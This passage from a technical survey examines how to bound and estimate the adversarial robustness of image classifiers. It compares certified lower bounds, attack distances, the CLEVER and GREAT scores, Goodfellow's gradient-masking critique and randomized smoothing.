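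Massena and colleagues compared their certificate with randomized smoothing on one network and found that smoothing needed more than 1,000 noise samples to do better. The smoothed network is a different function from the original, so its higher figure isn't necessarily a more accurate estimate of the original's robustness.

### Ranking networks

Certified accuracy is less reliable for ranking networks than for ranking verifiers, because it also depends on how easy each network is to verify. Suppose Model B, tested on the same 1,000 inputs as Model A, has a certified accuracy of 45 per cent and an accuracy under attack of 60 per cent, compared with 41 and 52 per cent for Model A. B's true robust accuracy could still be anywhere from 7 points lower than A's (45 against 52) to 19 points higher (60 against 41).

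One network is proved more robust than another only if its L exceeds the other's U. To prove that B is more robust, someone would have to prove B robust or break A on each of at least 71 more undecided inputs.

Chiu and colleagues give figures for five CIFAR-10 networks at an l2 radius of 24/255, which show how better proofs can produce a ranking:

| Network | Certified by SDP-CROWN | Certified by the new verifier | Unbroken by the attack |
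|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-B | 49.5% | 58% | 59.5% |
| CNN-A | 49% | 54% | 55.5% |
| ConvSmall | 43.5% | 51% | 52.5% |
| ConvDeep | 45.5% | 49.5% | 50% |
| CNN-C | 42.5% | 45.5% | 47% |

With SDP-CROWN's certificates, the intervals separate only two of the ten pairs, showing that CNN-B and CNN-A are each more robust than CNN-C. With the new certificates, they separate all ten pairs, and the networks rank in the order of the table. SDP-CROWN certified more images for ConvDeep than for ConvSmall, but ConvSmall is more robust, assuming the paper used the same images for both.

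Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, compared methods of training networks that are easier to certify. On CIFAR-10 with l-infinity changes up to 2/255, the robust accuracy of their network was between 65.20 and 68.38 per cent, and that of a network trained with a rival method, CC-DIST, was between 59.80 and 69.97 per cent. Their network's higher certified accuracy is an advantage for anyone who needs proofs, but the CC-DIST network may be more robust. At 8/255, the intervals are 35.60 to 36.46 for their network and 34.55 to 35.69 for the CC-DIST network, and they overlap by only 0.09 points.

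The paper's method trains each network to imitate an adversarially trained "teacher" network. At 2/255, the teacher classified 72.41 per cent of test images correctly under attack, but the verifier could not prove robustness for any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. The paper therefore puts the teacher's certified accuracy at about zero. The teacher has far lower certified accuracy than its student but higher accuracy under attack, so neither figure settles which network is more robust.

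Intervals that only touch give a weaker result. Maleki and Adibi certified 88 per cent of inputs for each of two MNIST networks, and their attack broke 12 per cent for LP-NN and 10 per cent for Grad-NN. On those inputs, LP-NN's robust accuracy is exactly 88 per cent and Grad-NN's is between 88 and 90 per cent, so Grad-NN is at least as robust. The linear-programming verifier alone had certified 82 per cent for LP-NN and 42 per cent for Grad-NN. LP-NN was easier for that verifier to certify because it had been trained with a linear-programming relaxation.

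### The separate error from sampling

These intervals describe only the inputs in the test set. If Model A's 1,000 test inputs are a random sample of the inputs it will receive in use, sampling error adds about 3 points at each end at 95 per cent confidence, so the interval for its robust accuracy in use is roughly 38 to 55 per cent. Testing more inputs would reduce the sampling error but not the 11-point gap.

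A proved ranking on a small test set may not hold on other inputs. The percentages that Chiu and colleagues report are all multiples of 0.5, as they would be with 200 images. With that many images, ConvSmall's proved lead over ConvDeep would be as little as two images, and each network's robust accuracy would have a sampling error of about 7 points. Testing both networks on the same images usually makes the sampling error of the difference smaller than the separate errors suggest. It doesn't remove the uncertainty from undecided inputs, because one network may be robust on an undecided image where the other is not.

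## The CLEVER score and the dispute over it

The rules for ordering bounds apply only to proved bounds and to changes that fooled the network. CLEVER, the sampling score that gave 0.071 in the opening case, provides neither. Weng and colleagues designed it for networks too large for the proof methods of 2018. It is the best-documented estimate without a guarantee, partly because its inventors published the cases in which it came out too high.

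### The bound behind the score

Let g(x) be the margin, the network's output for the class it predicts on the original image minus its output for one rival class. At the original image x₀ the margin is positive, and the network can switch to the rival only where the margin has fallen to zero. Suppose the margin is Lipschitz continuous, which means that some constant L_q (unrelated to the certified bound L) limits how fast it changes:

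$$|g(x) - g(y)| \le L_q \|x - y\|_p$$

Setting x = x₀ + δ and y = x₀ gives

$$g(x_0 + \delta) \ge g(x_0) - L_q \|\delta\|_p$$

The right-hand side is positive when the size of δ is below g(x₀)/L_q, so no change smaller than this can make the rival win. On a graph, the margin stays inside a double cone that starts at x₀ and has sides of slope ±L_q. The bound is the distance from x₀ at which the lower side reaches zero.

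The smallest valid L_q is the largest norm of g's gradient in the region. This norm must be dual to the one that measures the change (1/p + 1/q = 1), so l2 distances use the gradient's l2 norm and l-infinity distances use its l1 norm. Weng and colleagues use one-sided slopes to extend the proof to ReLU networks, which have kinks where no gradient exists. If L_q is valid only within a ball of radius R around the image, the bound is the smaller of g(x₀)/L_q and R.

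### The algorithm

Nobody can search a ball in 784 dimensions exhaustively for the steepest gradient, and an ImageNet photograph has 150,528. CLEVER samples the ball instead. In the original experiments it worked as follows:

1. Draw 1,024 random points from a ball of radius 5 around the image, compute the gradient norm at each, and keep the largest.
2. Repeat this 500 times, which gives 500 maxima from 512,000 gradients.
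3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima.
4. Use the upper end-point of the fitted distribution as L_q, divide the margin by it, and cap the result at 5.

The third step relies on extreme value theory. If the suitably rescaled maxima of increasingly large batches converge to a limiting distribution, that distribution belongs to one of three families. Only the reverse Weibull family has a finite upper end-point, so it suits gradient norms, which cannot exceed the Lipschitz constant. The fitted end-point cannot lie below the largest gradient norm in the sample and usually lies somewhat above it, so the fit extrapolates beyond the data.

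One batch took 2.9 seconds on a single graphics card for MobileNet, a small ImageNet network, and 8.9 seconds for the larger Inception-v3. All 500 batches therefore take 24 to 74 minutes per image and target class. Weng and colleagues found that 50 or 100 batches were usually enough.

### Where the guarantee is lost

The constant is in the denominator, so underestimating it makes the score too large. For an image with a margin of 2, a true constant of 10 and an r* of 0.3, the theorem guarantees a radius of 0.2. If sampling gives a constant of 8, the score is 0.25, which is above the guaranteed radius but still below r*. If sampling gives 5, the score is 0.4, which exceeds r*, so an adversarial example exists inside the supposedly safe radius.

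In this example, the score exceeds r* when the estimated constant is below 2/0.3, or about 6.7, which is the average rate at which the margin falls along the straight line from the image to the nearest adversarial example. A score above r* therefore means that the estimate of the steepest slope in the ball was lower than the average slope on that line, so the sampling missed more than one exceptionally steep spot.

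Sampling cannot rule this out. A proof of robustness needs an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, but *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (2026) points out that this constant is a supremum over the whole input space, so a sample that omits some inputs can give only a lower confidence bound.

Extreme value theory can't correct for a steep region that no sample hit, because that region doesn't affect the sampled maxima. The theorem also doesn't apply to every ReLU network. Weng and colleagues show in an appendix that with one hidden layer the gradient norm takes only finitely many values. As batches grow, their maxima all end up equal to the largest of these values, so no limiting curve of the required kind exists. There are so many possible values that a reverse Weibull curve may still fit the maxima of 1,024-point batches well, but the end-point then depends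 on the quality of the fit and not on the theorem.

Weng and colleagues checked the fit with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures how far the data stray from a curve. On ten of their eleven networks, the curve passed the test for at least 98 per cent of images. On the eleventh, an MNIST network with bounded ReLUs (units whose output also has an upper limit), the figure was between 93 and 98 per cent. The test is lenient because they had fitted each curve to the same maxima used to test it, and it does not assess gradients outside the sample.

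The samples also fall too far from the image. In a 784-dimensional ball of radius 5, the share of the volume within distance r of the centre is (r/5)^784. For r = 4.9 that is about 1.3 × 10⁻⁷, so 512,000 uniform samples have only a 7 per cent chance of including even one point closer than 4.9. Yet the stronger l2 attack on the MNIST networks succeeded at average distances between 1.1 and 2.6. Nearly all the sampled gradients therefore came from well beyond the adversarial examples, and the sampling could easily miss a steep region close to the image.

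### Scores above the attack's distance

Weng and colleagues compared CLEVER with two attacks, of which the Carlini–Wagner (CW) attack found the smaller l2 changes in nearly every test. They skipped misclassified images, used the same images and target classes for the attacks and the scores, and reported that every attack succeeded. They chose three targets per image: the class that the network considered least likely, a random class, and the runner-up, which they call "top-2". With eleven networks this gives 33 pairs of l2 averages, and in five of them the supposed lower bound is above the attack's upper bound:

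| Network | Target class | Mean CLEVER score | Mean CW distance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, bounded ReLU | Least likely | 3.312 | 2.349 | 1.41 |
| MNIST, bounded ReLU | Random | 2.565 | 1.923 | 1.33 |
| MNIST, bounded ReLU | Runner-up | 1.583 | 1.404 | 1.13 |
| MNIST, one hidden layer | Runner-up | 1.383 | 1.128 | 1.23 |
| CIFAR-10, one hidden layer | Runner-up | 0.599 | 0.262 | 2.29 |

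In each row, the score must have been too high on at least one image. Suppose Eᵢ is the score and Uᵢ is the attack's distance on image i. If the mean of E exceeds the mean of U over the same images, the differences Eᵢ − Uᵢ sum to more than zero, so at least one is positive. On that image, Eᵢ > Uᵢ ≥ r*ᵢ. The argument needs an attack distance for every image, because if the attack's average leaves out failed attacks, the mean score can exceed it even when no individual score is too high.

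The last row also shows that the score can miss differences between targets. For the CIFAR-10 network with one hidden layer, the attack's average distance fell from 1.123 for the least likely class to 0.673 for a random one and 0.262 for the runner-up, but the average CLEVER score barely changed, at 0.620, 0.597 and 0.599 respectively.

The average score can be below the average attack distance even when the score exceeds the distance on some images. On Inception-v3, with the least likely class as target, the mean score was 0.524 and the mean CW distance 0.628, yet the score exceeded the attack's distance on 25 per cent of the images. The share was 23 per cent for random targets and 15 per cent for runners-up. On two other ImageNet networks, MobileNet and ResNet-50, it was never above 4 per cent. In l-infinity, the score did not exceed the attack distance on any image for any of the three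 networks. The average scores there were at most about a third of the average attack distances, which left far more room for error in the constant.

Weng and colleagues note that the excess on Inception-v3 was usually fairly small and consider the score accurate for most images. But these percentages are minimums, because they include only the overestimates that an attack exposed. On any image where the CW attack missed a smaller change, the score may be above r* without being above U.

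### Goodfellow's staircase

These errors occurred in ordinary networks that nobody had designed to distort the score. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) showed how much worse the error can become. Its central objection is that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound", which it supports with a construction that requires no experiment.

Take an undefended network N and put a staircase function in front of it:

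$$h(x) = \frac{\lceil cx \rceil}{c}, \qquad f(x) = N(h(x))$$

With pixel values from 0 to 1 and c = 255, the function rounds each value up to the next level used in ordinary 8-bit images. It leaves 8-bit images unchanged, so any adversarial example for N in that format also fools f at the same distance. But f is flat on every step, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. CLEVER would sample only zero gradients, estimate a Lipschitz constant of zero, and return its capped score.

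CLEVER's theory covers only Lipschitz continuous functions, and a staircase has jumps. Goodfellow therefore replaced each jump with a narrow linear ramp, which satisfies the theory. A sample reveals a slope only if at least one of its coordinates lands on a ramp. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates, so 512,000 samples contain about 1.57 billion. If the ramps take up a fraction 10⁻¹² of each coordinate's range, the expected number of hits is 0.00157, so the chance of seeing any ramp is about 0.16 per cent, or one image in 640.

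This example does not contradict the theorem. The ramps are 10¹² times as steep as the original line, so the true Lipschitz constant can be about 10¹² times that of N. Dividing by it would give a valid lower bound of almost zero. CLEVER would instead report its highest possible score, even though the network would be about as easy to fool as before.

Goodfellow also argued that no real program meets the Lipschitz condition. Computers round numbers to a finite number of digits, so any function that isn't constant changes in small jumps. The ramps in the calculation above are each about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ wide, while neighbouring 32-bit numbers between 0.5 and 1 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so 32-bit software would compute the ramps as jumps. Sigmoid units, whose S-shaped response flattens out at both ends, are a more practical concern. When such a unit saturates, its gradient can round to zero, and CLEVER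 then measures the network as flat even though it wasn't designed to contain a staircase.

Goodfellow's last point is that CLEVER does not warn the user when its assumptions fail. A high score may therefore come from a robust network or a masked one. A careful user would notice 512,000 zero gradients and would be suspicious of a score equal to the cap, but a small variation on the staircase removes both signs. If each step has a slope of 0.1 instead of 0, and steep ramps make up the rest of the height, the sampled gradients shrink to about a tenth of their original size. The reverse Weibull curve fits them about as well as before, and the score rises about tenfold unless it reaches the cap.

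The variation also passes a check that Weng and colleagues recommend, which is to keep doubling the number of batches until the score stops changing. More samples would keep finding the same shallow slopes. Comparing the score with an attack can expose this version, because the smaller gradients still point in the same direction as before. An attack that uses only their signs works about as well as it does on N, and may find an adversarial example at a distance below the inflated score. Goodfellow's flat steps are harder to expose this way, because they give a gradient-following attack no direction. If the attack finds no adversarial example, or only a distant one, the comparison doesn't reveal that the score is too high.

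### The inventors' reply

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, replied that these concerns "can be safely eliminated". Their main remedy is Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), which earlier researchers had developed to attack masked networks. BPDA applies the staircase as usual when computing the network's output, but computes the gradient as if the staircase returned its input unchanged. This is reasonable as long as h(x) is close to x.

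They tested this on DenseNet-121, an ImageNet network with 121 layers, using 100 images and skipping those it misclassified. One transformation cut each colour channel from 8 bits to 3, and the other applied JPEG compression at 75 per cent quality. The average l2 scores were:

| Target class | No transformation | 3-bit colour | JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runner-up | 0.142 | 0.102 | 0.115 |
| Random | 0.356 | 0.262 | 0.278 |
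| Least likely | 0.447 | 0.347 | 0.363 |

The transformations lowered the scores by 19 to 28 per cent, so the masking did not inflate them. This answers the staircase example when the evaluator knows that the staircase is there. The paper gives no scores for the transformed networks without BPDA, so the size of the error that BPDA prevented is unknown.

Because BPDA uses the gradient of the network behind the transformation, the corrected score estimates how that network responds to changes in its own input, rather than r* for the complete system. Weng and colleagues call this "intrinsic" robustness. The distinction can matter for 3-bit colour, where a pixel at level 31 reaches the network as 0 but a pixel at level 32 reaches it as 32. A tiny change to the image can therefore become a large change to the network's input, and the complete system has no finite Lipschitz constant. The distinction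 hardly matters for Goodfellow's 255-level staircase.

The reply's other arguments only partly answer the objections. CLEVER works on logits, the raw outputs before the final layer turns them into probabilities. This avoids saturation in that layer but not in units deeper in the network. Random sampling can reach points outside a small region of masked gradients around the image, but a staircase function is flat almost everywhere, so the sampled gradients would still be zero.

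Weng and colleagues also argue that Goodfellow's concerns apply to a black-box setting, where the user sees only outputs and has to estimate gradients from small differences between them. CLEVER uses backpropagation, which differentiates the formula for each layer, so ordinary rounding of the outputs does little harm. This is a good answer to the claim that finite precision rules out the method altogether, but a poor one to the staircase, because backpropagation also gives zero gradients on its flat steps. Weng and colleagues say the score will be reasonable "unless backpropagation fails", but a user with a masked network may not know that it has failed.

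BPDA works only after someone has found the masking step and chosen a substitute for it. Bit-depth reduction and JPEG compression are easy to spot in a program, but if training has saturated hidden units or flattened the function around the data, there is no separate layer to replace. Goodfellow had accepted that CLEVER might give reasonable estimates to users who know about the masking and can remove it. The two papers largely agree about known masking, and the reply does not solve the problem of masking that goes unnoticed. BPDA also does not turn the estimate into a bound, because the constant still comes from a sample of gradients, which are now approximate.

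The same paper proposes a second-order version of CLEVER for networks with smooth activations. It takes the norm b of the gradient at the image and the largest norm a of the second-derivative matrix anywhere in the ball. The margin at distance r is then at least g(x₀) − br − ar²/2, which stays non-negative up to

$$r = \frac{-b + \sqrt{b^2 + 2a\,g(x_0)}}{a}$$

The value of a again comes from sampling, so this version can also overestimate. On a CIFAR-10 network, its average score for runner-up targets was 0.026, compared with 0.024 for the original version and 0.101 for the CW attack. For random targets, it was 0.036, compared with 0.049 for the original. Weng and colleagues count a higher score as an improvement. That would be right for two proved lower bounds, but an estimate may be higher only because the sampling missed more of the curvature.

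### The score in work from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers describe CLEVER differently. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) calls estimates like CLEVER's scalable and often tight but without formal certificates. *Lipschitz-Aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (Han and Kim, 2025) lists CLEVER among attempts to compute tighter upper bounds on the local Lipschitz constant, although CLEVER's estimate may be too low. Han and Kim's results don't depend on it, since they measured robustness with a gradient attack and a complete verifier.

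*Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Raj, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) goes further and lists CLEVER among "certified robustness metrics". It reports scores below 1.5 for reconnaissance traffic and above 8.0 for brute-force attacks, but these scores are not certified bounds. One of the paper's three model types is a random forest, which combines many decision trees and has a piecewise constant output. Its gradient is zero almost everywhere, as on Goodfellow's staircase, so the standard CLEVER algorithm cannot measure its robustness.

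Papers also compute CLEVER with different settings. *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (2026) uses it as a comparison metric with 100 sampled points per image, about one five-thousandth of the original number, and an l2 radius of 0.1 instead of 5. Sampling fewer points makes it easier to miss a steep region. Under the original algorithm, the radius also caps the score, so two images with bounds of 0.2 and 2 would both score 0.1. CLEVER scores from different papers are therefore comparable only if the radius and the number of samples match.

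Some newer methods use ideas from CLEVER but are not presented as bounds. *Can Attack Difficulty Be Characterized Before Optimization?* (2026) introduces Quad-CLEVER, which uses local slope and curvature to predict how much computation various attacks will need. The paper states that the score is not a certified radius. An error in scale matters less here because the score predicts relative effort.

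Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) use CLEVER as a baseline for ranking models by robustness in *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy*. They object that it depends on class margins, a chosen norm and repeated gradient sampling, and that it does not extend reliably to models that give text answers to questions about images. Their alternative checks whether the network's gradient follows the visible structure of the image, and needs one gradient per image. Ranking 14 image classifiers with ten images each took 18 seconds with their method and 4 minutes with CLEVER.

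A ranking can be right even if every score is too high, so ranking models is a less demanding use of CLEVER than bounding r*. Wang and colleagues judge each method by how often its ranking agrees with the order given by attacks, which they explicitly do not treat as ground truth. If one model masks its gradients, both the attacks and CLEVER may rank it too high, and their agreement would wrongly count in CLEVER's favour.

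## Why lying between two bounds does not show accuracy

An estimate such as CLEVER can lie between a proved lower bound and the distance an attack needed and still be inaccurate, although people commonly argue that this position shows it is about right. In the opening case, the proof gives 0.034, the attack gives 0.129, and CLEVER gives 0.071. Estimates of 0.035 and 0.128 would also lie between the bounds, but they differ by a factor of 3.7, so they can't both be close to the true average.

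An estimate is also more likely to lie between the bounds when the bounds are looser. For a six-layer CIFAR-10 network, Weng and colleagues report average l-infinity distances of 0.0009 for the certified lower bound, 0.0131 for the CLEVER estimate and 0.0187 for the upper bound from an attack. CLEVER's average lies between the bounds, but it could be anything from 30 per cent below the true average to more than 14 times the true average.

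The argument does work when the bounds are close together. If L is 0.075 and U is 0.080, any number between them is within 7 per cent of r*. In that case the bounds establish the accuracy, and E adds almost nothing.

### A test against exact values

Weng and colleagues, whose paper supplied the opening case, also ran Reluplex on two MNIST networks small enough for it to compute r* exactly. One network had two layers of 20 neurons and the other had three. For the two-layer network, the exact r* averaged 0.0777 in the l-infinity norm over 100 images with random target classes. The tightest certified lower bound averaged 0.0319, the CLEVER estimate 0.0428 and the attack's upper bound 0.0806. CLEVER was between the bounds but 45 per cent too low, while the attack was only 4 per cent too high. For the three-layer network, the exact average was 0.0682, compared with 0.0246 for the certified bound,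 0.0385 for CLEVER and 0.0811 for the attack.

The plain midpoint of the proof and the attack on the two-layer network is 0.0563, which is 28 per cent too low and so nearer than CLEVER. Even a number drawn at random from the interval would have been nearer than CLEVER's average about three times in four. The paper's appendix adds results for two other kinds of target class, and the order of the errors is the same in all six cases:

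| Layers | Target class | Exact average | Proof | CLEVER | Midpoint | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Runner-up | 0.0415 | −52% | −43% | −23% | +6% |
| 2 | Random | 0.0777 | −59% | −45% | −28% | +4% |
| 2 | Least likely | 0.1171 | −61% | −43% | −28% | +5% |
| 3 | Runner-up | 0.0423 | −60% | −47% | −23% | +13% |
| 3 | Random | 0.0682 | −64% | −44% | −23% | +19% |
| 3 | Least likely | 0.1045 | −69% | −46% | −31% | +7% |

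The table shows errors in averages over images. An attack's distance is never below r*, so its errors on different images cannot cancel, and the error in its average equals its average error per image. CLEVER and the midpoint can err in either direction, so their average errors per image may be larger than the errors in the table. The attack's lead over CLEVER therefore also holds for the average error per image, but the midpoint's lead is certain only for the error in the average.

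The paper nevertheless describes CLEVER as "a good robustness estimate close to the true minimum distortion". On these networks, CLEVER's estimates are too low by a factor of 1.8 to 1.9. The paper's use of "close" is consistent, since it also applies the word to its own proved bounds, which it puts at a half to a third of the exact values. Elsewhere it calls CLEVER an estimate of a lower bound, which is a different claim, because a perfect estimate of a loose lower bound could easily be 45 per cent below r*. The table can't be used to test this second claim, because it doesn't give the exact value of that bound.

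### What two small networks cannot show

This check does not show that attacks are usually the most accurate method, because it covers only two tiny networks, one data set and one norm. An attack's search may be much easier on 40 or 60 neurons than on thousands. Reluplex did not supply exact values in l2, the norm in which CLEVER's scores have most often been too high. Nobody had exact values in any norm for the paper's larger networks, which have two to seven layers of 1,024 or 2,048 neurons.

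The same data show that a correction can work on small networks and fail badly on larger ones. CLEVER's error on the small networks was so steady that multiplying all six averages by 1.8 brings each within about 5 per cent of the exact value, closer than the attack in every row. On the six larger networks, again with random targets, the corrected average exceeds the attack's average on three. On the six-layer CIFAR-10 network, for example, it is 0.0236, against the attack's 0.0187. The corrected score must therefore be too high on at least some of those images.

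### Weak attacks, averages and circular support

In the original CLEVER paper, Weng and colleagues count a score as inaccurate only when it exceeds the distance an attack found. By that measure, a method that returned zero for every image would never count as inaccurate.

A weaker attack also makes the score look better. On Inception-v3, up to a quarter of the l2 scores exceeded the CW attack's distance, which averaged between 0.3 and 0.6. I-FGSM, an attack that takes repeated steps along the sign of the gradient, had average l2 distances between 2.1 and 2.3. No score exceeded I-FGSM's distance, so the apparent error rate fell to zero although the scores were the same.

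The test is even easier to pass when it compares averages, because averages can hide individual errors, as they did for Inception-v3. Suppose an attack fools a network at a distance of 0.2 on each of two images, and the scores are 0.05 and 0.25. The average score, 0.15, is below the average attack distance of 0.2, but the second score is certainly too high.

Another weak argument uses the attack and the estimate as evidence for each other. Weng and colleagues take the closeness of the CW distances to the CLEVER scores as a sign that CW is a strong attack, even nearly optimal. They also judge the scores by comparing them with CW. If r* is 0.1, a score of 0.45 and an attack distance of 0.5 are close to each other, but both are far too high. Gradient masking could cause this by inflating both numbers. Agreement is much stronger evidence when the two methods are unlikely to fail for the same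 reason.

The paper suggests that a large gap between the CLEVER score and an attack's result may mean that a better attack exists. The exact results show that this inference can also be wrong. On the two-layer network with random targets, the attack's average was almost twice CLEVER's, but no attack could have lowered the attack's average by more than 4 per cent.

### GREAT Score and its ceiling

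Some newer scores rely on a different kind of validation, agreement with a ranking of models. Li, Chen and Ho (2023), in *GREAT Score*, proposed a score that needs no attack and no gradients. A generative model produces artificial images, and the classifier assigns each one a probability, or similar confidence value between 0 and 1, for every class. For an image x of class c, the score is

$$g(x)=\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}}\;\max\Big\{f_c(x)-\max_{k\neq c}f_k(x),\;0\Big\}$$

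where f_k(x) is the confidence in class k. The score is zero for a misclassified image and can never exceed √(π/2), or about 1.253. The paper presents it as a certified lower bound on r* in l2 for each image, and its average as a certified lower bound on the average r*.

To verify the score, Li and colleagues show that it was below the CW attack's distance on 20 generated images, and that its average was below CW's average for all 17 CIFAR-10 models tested. A score of zero would pass both tests. The score could also pass them if the proof behind it were invalid, and a valid proof would make them unnecessary.

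The certificate is doubtful because its score can change when r* does not. A softmax turns a network's raw outputs into probabilities that add up to 1. Dividing the outputs by a small number first, called the temperature, makes those probabilities more extreme but keeps the classes in the same order, so every decision and every r* stays the same. But as the temperature approaches zero, the score of every correctly classified image approaches 1.253. An image with an r* of 0.1 would then have a supposedly certified radius 12 times too large. Confidence therefore can't bound r* without a limit on how fast it changes between nearby images, and the theorem as stated sets no such limit.

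The paper's own results point to the same problem. It describes a calibration step that chooses the temperature, and it counts the resulting increase in the scores as an improvement because it narrows the gap to CW. For the model that the paper calls Rebuffi_extra, the average rose from 0.507 to 1.216, still below CW's 1.859. A stronger set of attacks, AutoAttack, left 87.2 per cent of the generated images correctly classified at an l2 radius of 0.5. On the other 12.8 per cent, r* is at most 0.5. If every score were a valid lower bound, the average could be no higher than

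$$0.872\times1.253+0.128\times0.5\approx1.157$$

The reported average, 1.216, is higher than this. If both results come from the same 500 images, at least about 8 per cent of the images must have scores above their r*. The comparison with CW's average did not reveal this.

### Agreement with a leaderboard

Li and colleagues also compared their ranking of the 17 models with RobustBench, a public leaderboard based on accuracy under AutoAttack. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. Calibration raised the correlation from 0.66 to 0.90. But multiplying every score by ten would leave the correlation unchanged, so a high correlation is not evidence that the scores are the right size.

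The 0.90 correlation is also weaker evidence about the models' order than it appears, because the calibration chose the temperature that best matched the models' ranking to their ranking by CW distance. The score was therefore no longer independent of attacks. When AutoAttack ran on the generated images instead of the leaderboard's test images, the correlation was only 0.69. The paper points out that AutoAttack's own rankings at radii of 0.3 and 0.7 have a correlation of 0.95, so different measures of robustness need not agree perfectly. That is a fair defence of the score, but it also makes agreement with any one ranking weaker evidence of accuracy.

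The dependence on confidence matters most when a user can't see inside the model. Li and colleagues scored six online services that classify faces as male or female, and the scores ranged from 0.58 to 1.05. Some of this spread may reflect how each company scales the probabilities it returns, which is unrelated to how easily someone could fool the service.

*GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026) splits the same score by class to find where a model is weakest. It also replaces the attack-based calibration with one that chooses the temperature at which the ranking best matches the models' accuracy on unaltered images. Rebuffi_extra's calibrated score is 0.330 with this method, compared with 1.216 in the earlier paper. The uncalibrated scores, 0.465 and 0.507, are similar, so most of the difference comes from the calibration. Both papers report similar correlations with RobustBench, 0.871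 and 0.897. At most one of the two calibrated scores can be close to the model's average r*, and the correlations don't show which, if either, is.

The 0.871 figure is itself doubtful. Ranking the 17 models by the uncalibrated scores in Shah and colleagues' appendix reproduces their reported uncalibrated correlation of 0.662. The same calculation with the calibrated scores gives about 0.52, so on those figures calibration made the ranking worse. One of the score columns may contain an error, or 0.871 may describe some other comparison.

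The reported correlation for ImageNet is a perfect 1.000, but it covers only five models. The uncalibrated ranking already matched the leaderboard except for two adjacent models, so calibration only had to swap them. The comparison also could not have tested the size of the score, because the leaderboard measures robustness in l-infinity and the score is meant to bound l2 distances.

### What can be said for such estimates

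Checking an estimate against bounds is still worthwhile, because an estimate outside a valid interval is wrong. Passing the check is also evidence of accuracy, to the extent that an inaccurate estimate would have failed. If an accurate estimate always falls in the interval and an inaccurate one does so with probability p, passing multiplies the odds that the estimate is accurate by 1/p. The odds rise by only 11 per cent if p is 0.9, as it might be with loose bounds, but tenfold if p is 0.1. Repeating the check on many images helps less than it seems, because estimates that share a bias can all fall inside their intervals. CLEVER's average was 43 to 47 per cent too low in all six exact tests, yet it lay between the bounds every time.

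A rough score can also rank models correctly, sometimes better than a more accurate one does. For random targets, the two-layer network was more robust than the three-layer one, with exact values of 0.0777 and 0.0682. CLEVER ranked them correctly, while the attack came much closer to both exact values but ranked them in the wrong order by a small margin. For runner-up targets, the attack ranked them correctly and CLEVER did not, although the exact averages differed by only 2 per cent. A score that is far too low may therefore still be useful for choosing between two models. Its ranking needs to be tested on models whose true order is known, and passing that test doesn't justify quoting the score as a distance.

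### Evidence that would support accuracy

The most direct evidence that a score is accurate is a small error on individual inputs for which a complete verifier has found r*. Comparing averages is not enough, because errors can cancel. If r* is 0.10 on two images, scores of 0.02 and 0.18 average exactly 0.10, though each is off by 80 per cent. A useful test would measure the typical error, the worst error, and the share of inputs on which the score exceeds r*.

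The networks also have to vary in depth, architecture and training method, since an error that was consistent across two small networks did not stay the same on larger ones. Any correction factor or temperature should be set using one group of networks and tested on another. The midpoint of the available bounds is a natural baseline, because an estimate that is no more accurate than the midpoint adds little for someone who already has the bounds.

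Some of the test networks should have masked gradients, because Weng and colleagues expect CLEVER to be used on such networks and extended it to handle them. They demonstrated the extension on a 121-layer ImageNet network, far larger than the two networks that Reluplex solved. Testing the extension's accuracy would require networks with masked gradients whose r* is known.

One way to build a masked network with a known r* is to start from a small network that a verifier has already solved. Transforming its outputs so that they are almost flat except near the decision boundary makes the gradients nearly vanish over most of the input space. Every decision stays the same, so r* does too. An estimate that changes a lot under this transformation must be wrong on at least one of the two networks. This comparison also works on networks too large for any verifier, because it doesn't require knowing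 r*.

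## Reading estimates that hold only with some probability

A robustness figure that comes with a probability can mean one of two things. "No change of up to 0.5 alters the answer, at 99.9 per cent confidence" is a worst-case guarantee that could be false because of unlucky sampling. "At most three in a million changes of up to 0.5 alter the answer" describes how common harmful changes are and allows that some exist. The first can serve as a lower bound L, but the second can't, because r* depends only on the nearest harmful change, however rare such changes are. CLEVER, which samples gradients, provides neither kind of result.

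### How randomized smoothing produces a guarantee

Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, call randomized smoothing the most popular certified defence. Its standard form comes from Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. It starts from any base classifier f and builds a smoothed classifier g, which gives the class that f chooses most often when the input carries random noise:

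$$g(x) = \arg\max_{c}\; P\big(f(x+\varepsilon)=c\big), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

The noise is Gaussian, with standard deviation σ in every pixel. Nobody can compute these probabilities exactly for a neural network, so the certification procedure estimates them:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies of the image and take the most frequent class as a guess at g's answer.
2. Classify 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count the votes for that class.
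3. Convert the count into a lower bound p on the class's true probability with the Clopper–Pearson method, which finds the probability at which a count this high or higher would occur with probability α. The bound is too high in at most a share α of runs. Cohen and colleagues usually set α to 0.001.
4. Abstain if p is one half or less. Otherwise, certify the l2 radius R = σΦ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function.

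The formula in the last step comes from a worst-case argument. If an attacker moves the image by δ, the noisy copies move with it, and the vote share of the winning class may fall. Cohen and colleagues show that, among all base classifiers with a vote share of p at the original image, the share falls furthest for one with a flat decision boundary perpendicular to δ. For that classifier, it falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ), which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). Because this is the worst case, the guarantee needs no assumptions about f. For example, if p is 0.977, the certified radius is about 2σ.

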